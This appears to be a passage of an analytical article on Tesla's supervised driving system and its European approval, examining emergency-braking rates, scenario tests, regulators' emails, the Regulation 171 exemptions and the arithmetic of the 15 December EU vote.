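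Tesla could deal with this by giving a random half of new subscribers access to the system for a year and comparing collisions across all driving in both groups, whether or not the system was on. Suppose 70,000 cars drive 15,000 km a year each, the owners with access use the system for a third of that distance, and it prevents 70% of collisions while it is on. The group with access would have about 23% fewer collisions. Detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 1.1 billion km in total, which is roughly what the 70,000 cars drive in a year.

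Nobody outside the approval process can yet check the European figures against the regulators' data. The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which has seen both, wrote in emails to drivers that Tesla's published statistics make the cars look safer than the data the regulators are reviewing. Reuters reported this in August, before the September release. Dudley Curtis of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, suggested that Tesla give its data to a university for independent verification.

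### Emergency braking on small European streets

The most informative European result in Tesla's evidence file concerns automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car detects an imminent collision. It happens far more often than crashes, so a smaller fleet can produce a usable rate. These are the activations per million miles from January to October 2025, with the number of events for the small European test fleet in brackets:

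| Road class | North America, manual | North America, with the system | Europe, manual | Europe, with the system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Motorways | 119 | 31 | 113 | 8 (4) |
| Arterial roads | 176 | 34 | 304 | 7 (1) |
| Urban collectors | 231 | 44 | 454 | 119 (27) |
| Local access roads | 344 | 56 | 654 | 683 (37) |

On local roads in North America, the system had 84% less emergency braking than human drivers, but on local roads in Europe it had no measurable advantage over them. Emergency braking was about twice as common on European local roads as on North American ones when people drove, and 12 times as common when the system did. On motorways, the system's emergency braking was less common in Europe than in North America.

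This would be expected if skill learned on American roads carried over well to motorways and poorly to small streets, but there are other possible explanations. Because Tesla's test operators avoid intervening, emergency braking may have occurred in situations where an American owner would already have braked. The operators may also have sought out difficult streets. Tesla points out that the European figure comes from just 54,000 miles and several software versions. The figure's 95% range is 481 to 941 activations per million miles. Even 481 is more than eight times the American rate, so chance does not explain the difference.

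In a summary elsewhere in the file, Tesla claims "74-97% lower AEB activation rates across all road classes", but its table contradicts this for European local roads.

The file also counts hard braking and hard cornering, both defined as 3 m/s² or more. On European roads other than motorways, the system braked this hard 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, against 15.6 for human drivers. Such counts are useful on dry roads, but tyres on snow can slide at 2 m/s², so a car could skid through a bend without being counted as cornering hard. A fleet could even appear to drive more gently because it drove more on snow.

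### Scenario tests in six cities

Tesla also ran more than 230,000 scenario tests on fixed routes in six European cities. Each test is an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, roundabout or pedestrian crossing. Tesla reports an overall pass rate above 99% and no safety-critical events. ecomento gives a pass rate of 98% for the September announcement, and more than 98% in rain, in fog, by day and at night. It does not mention snow.

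A system with a 99% pass rate can still fail often, because a car meets many such scenarios on each drive. If failures were independent, a trip through 100 scenarios would have a 63% chance of including at least one failure. At roundabouts the system passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests, so it failed about 77 times, or once in every 91 tests. Most of these failures may have been harmless, such as stopping when the way was clear.

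The system also encountered fewer different places than the number of tests suggests. A car that passes the same traffic light 500 times provides good evidence about that light, but not about 500 others. The routes were in large cities, so the results don't apply to hill towns or mountain passes.

Another widely repeated claim is that the system drives no faster than surrounding traffic 98% of the time. Tesla based this figure on 708 European samples in which the car exceeded the speed limit it had detected. The sample would therefore exclude a case in which the car mistook a 30 km/h zone for a 50 km/h road, as it did in Brussels, and drove at 48 km/h.

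### What the driver contributes

All the crash figures from owners' cars describe the system together with a supervising driver. If the system makes *e* dangerous errors per million kilometres and the driver catches a share *s* of them, the remaining crash rate is

*c* = *e*(1 − *s*)

Two systems can have the same crash rate even if one makes dangerous errors 100 times as often, because its drivers may catch more of them. A system that makes a dangerous error every 10,000 km, with drivers who catch 99.9% of them, crashes once every 10 million km. A system that makes one every million km has the same crash rate if its drivers catch 90%.

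A low crash rate can't show how well a driving policy handles new places. When owners first take a car onto an Alpine pass, they may watch it closely and correct many of its mistakes, so the crash rate could stay the same even if the system's error rate rose sharply. Interventions per kilometre on that kind of road would reveal the increase, provided the drivers were trained to intervene at the same point.

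The combined rate still matters to other road users, who want to avoid a crash whether the driver or the system prevents it. If the system accounts for the whole adjusted difference in the European figures, its users had about 28 fewer collisions from April to August than they would have had driving manually. But the rate will stay low only if drivers keep paying attention. ETSC argues that people supervise a system less carefully the more capable it seems. If so, *s* in the formula would fall as *e* fell, and some of the improvement would be lost.

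### The Nordic officials' emails

*Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes emails between regulators that Reuters obtained through public records requests. In January 2026, Jukka Juhola of the Finnish transport agency questioned Tesla's winter demonstrations and asked whether the company was really introducing "hands-free driving also on icy 80 km/h roads". Nordic officials also wondered how the car would handle moose, and whether drivers could bypass the features meant to stop them using a phone. Hans Nordin of the Swedish Transport Agency was surprised that the system could exceed speed limits.

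Other comments were favourable. Danish official Frank Schack Rasmussen wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour. A Dutch official described how well the system had handled the roundabout at the Arc de Triomphe, one of the most chaotic in Paris.

Both kinds of comment are weak evidence about how often the system fails. Juhola was asking a question before he had seen RDW's documentation, not reporting a failure, and Rasmussen and the Dutch official were describing individual drives. The emails are more useful for showing where experienced officials had doubts, since they were impressed by the system in dense city traffic but worried about ice.

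Finland has since allowed the system, so its agency found the evidence sufficient overall. The agency told Reuters that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but it was still concerned about "steep, windy roads" (presumably winding) and about whether drivers could safely take over after a sudden mistake. Lautier reports in *Tesla FSD : feu vert de la France avant le vote européen* that an update RDW approved on 16 November requires drivers to keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. The rule does not cover a car travelling at 80 km/h on ice, which moves 22 metres in the second a startled driver might need to grasp the wheel and begin to steer.

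### UN Regulation 171 and the exemptions

UN Regulation 171 sets the European rules for driver control assistance systems, the legal category for supervised systems like Tesla's. When the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted it in 2024, the regulation required the car to monitor the driver and to prompt a driver whose hands had been off the wheel for about five seconds. It also required manufacturers to report to the approval authority once a year, as Živě.cz's *Autonomní Tesly budou příští rok jezdit i v Evropě* (2024) described.

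Tesla's system does not comply with the regulation, so RDW approved it under Article 39 of EU Regulation 2018/858, which allows exemptions for new technology. Tesla asked for permission to:

- let the car start manoeuvres such as lane changes by itself on motorways, without asking for hands on the wheel;
- do the same on all other roads;
- let the car begin a manoeuvre even when it has just warned the driver to pay attention;
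- corner harder than the regulation allows;
- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to match the traffic.

Tesla argues that rules written for predictable, programmed systems don't suit a network that learned from human driving, and that some of those rules would stop the car from making safe, natural movements. The second exemption matters most for European towns and Alpine roads. Ford and BMW already had European approvals for hands-free driving, but only on motorways.

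An Article 39 approval is valid at first only in the country that grants it, but other EU countries may recognise it individually. By late November 2026, eleven had recognised the Dutch approval: Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy. A country does not have to repeat the Dutch tests on its own roads to recognise the approval.

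For EU-wide approval, the European Commission needs the support of the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, in which every member state has a vote. At least 15 of the 27 countries must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.

### Opponents and supporters

ETSC wants member states to vote against approval. Its *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* objects that a committee meeting in private would turn one country's decision into a rule for the whole continent. Under Article 40 of the same EU regulation, an authorisation would also oblige the Commission to bring Regulation 171 into line, so hands-free driving in towns could become the norm for other manufacturers too. ETSC points out that Europe has no equivalent of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes independently. After two fatal crashes involving Ford's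 hands-free system, the board's head concluded that such systems are mainly for convenience rather than safety. KultureGeek's *Tesla FSD : la France donne son feu vert pour la conduite assistée* reports that ETSC still objects to the secrecy of the Dutch tests and to the system's speeding.

Supporters argue that delaying approval also leads to deaths. Tesla says the system is already saving lives where it is legal and that bureaucracy is keeping the rest of Europe from benefiting. RDW says that the system makes roads safer when used correctly, because it supports drivers and strictly monitors their attention. According to Basenor, the Swedish government said in September that it wanted EU-wide approval, although Swedish road officials had objected to parts of the system.

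The two sides disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Tesla's European figures make a large increase in crashes unlikely on the roads where owners have used the system so far. This is a reasonable argument for allowing it there under close monitoring, but a much weaker one for allowing it on snowy passes, for which neither Tesla nor RDW has published any rates. An approval with conditions, such as requiring hands on the wheel on snow until a winter's data are available, would meet some of ETSC's concerns without withdrawing the system from Dutch motorways.

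### The vote on 15 December

The committee discussed the system at two meetings in 2026 without voting. The Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 to 15 December, and its agenda listed the item "with possible vote". Tesla Mag (2026) calculated how far the likely supporters would get:

| Countries in favour | Number | Share of EU population |
|---|---:|---:|
| The twelve that already allow the system | 12 | 28.6% |
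| With Germany | 13 | 47.1% |
| With Germany and France | 14 | 62.4% |
| Needed | 15 | 65% |

Germany promised its support in October, after Tesla agreed to a new name and a lower speed offset. France had refused in July, partly because it thought the system did too little to keep drivers attentive at junctions and roundabouts. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. In a statement quoted in Journal Auto's *Tesla : la France donne enfin son feu vert* (2026), the transport ministry cited French road tests and changes that Tesla made at France's request.

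The French tests are as opaque as the Dutch ones. Tesla supplied two cars, and AutoSpies' *France Flips To Yes* (2026) reports that the testing company UTAC tested them in August and September. But Clubic's *La France votera pour la conduite assistée de Tesla dans l’UE* reports that the ministry authorised the tests in September. Lautier notes that the minister disclosed neither the test protocol nor the changes Tesla made, so it is impossible to tell whether the tests included an Alpine road.

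Even with Germany and France, and assuming that all twelve countries vote in favour, Tesla would need at least one more country. Sweden alone would not be enough, because it has about 2.4% of the EU's population and would bring the total to 15 countries but only about 64.8% of the population. Sweden and Greece together would be enough, as would Spain, whose position was still unknown when France announced its decision.

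A vote in favour would make the approval valid in all 27 EU countries once the Commission adopted the decision, and Tesla would then choose when to activate the system in each. The Danish road authority, cited in TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish*, says that if the EU rejected it, the Dutch approval would lapse after six months and the national approvals based on it would end too.
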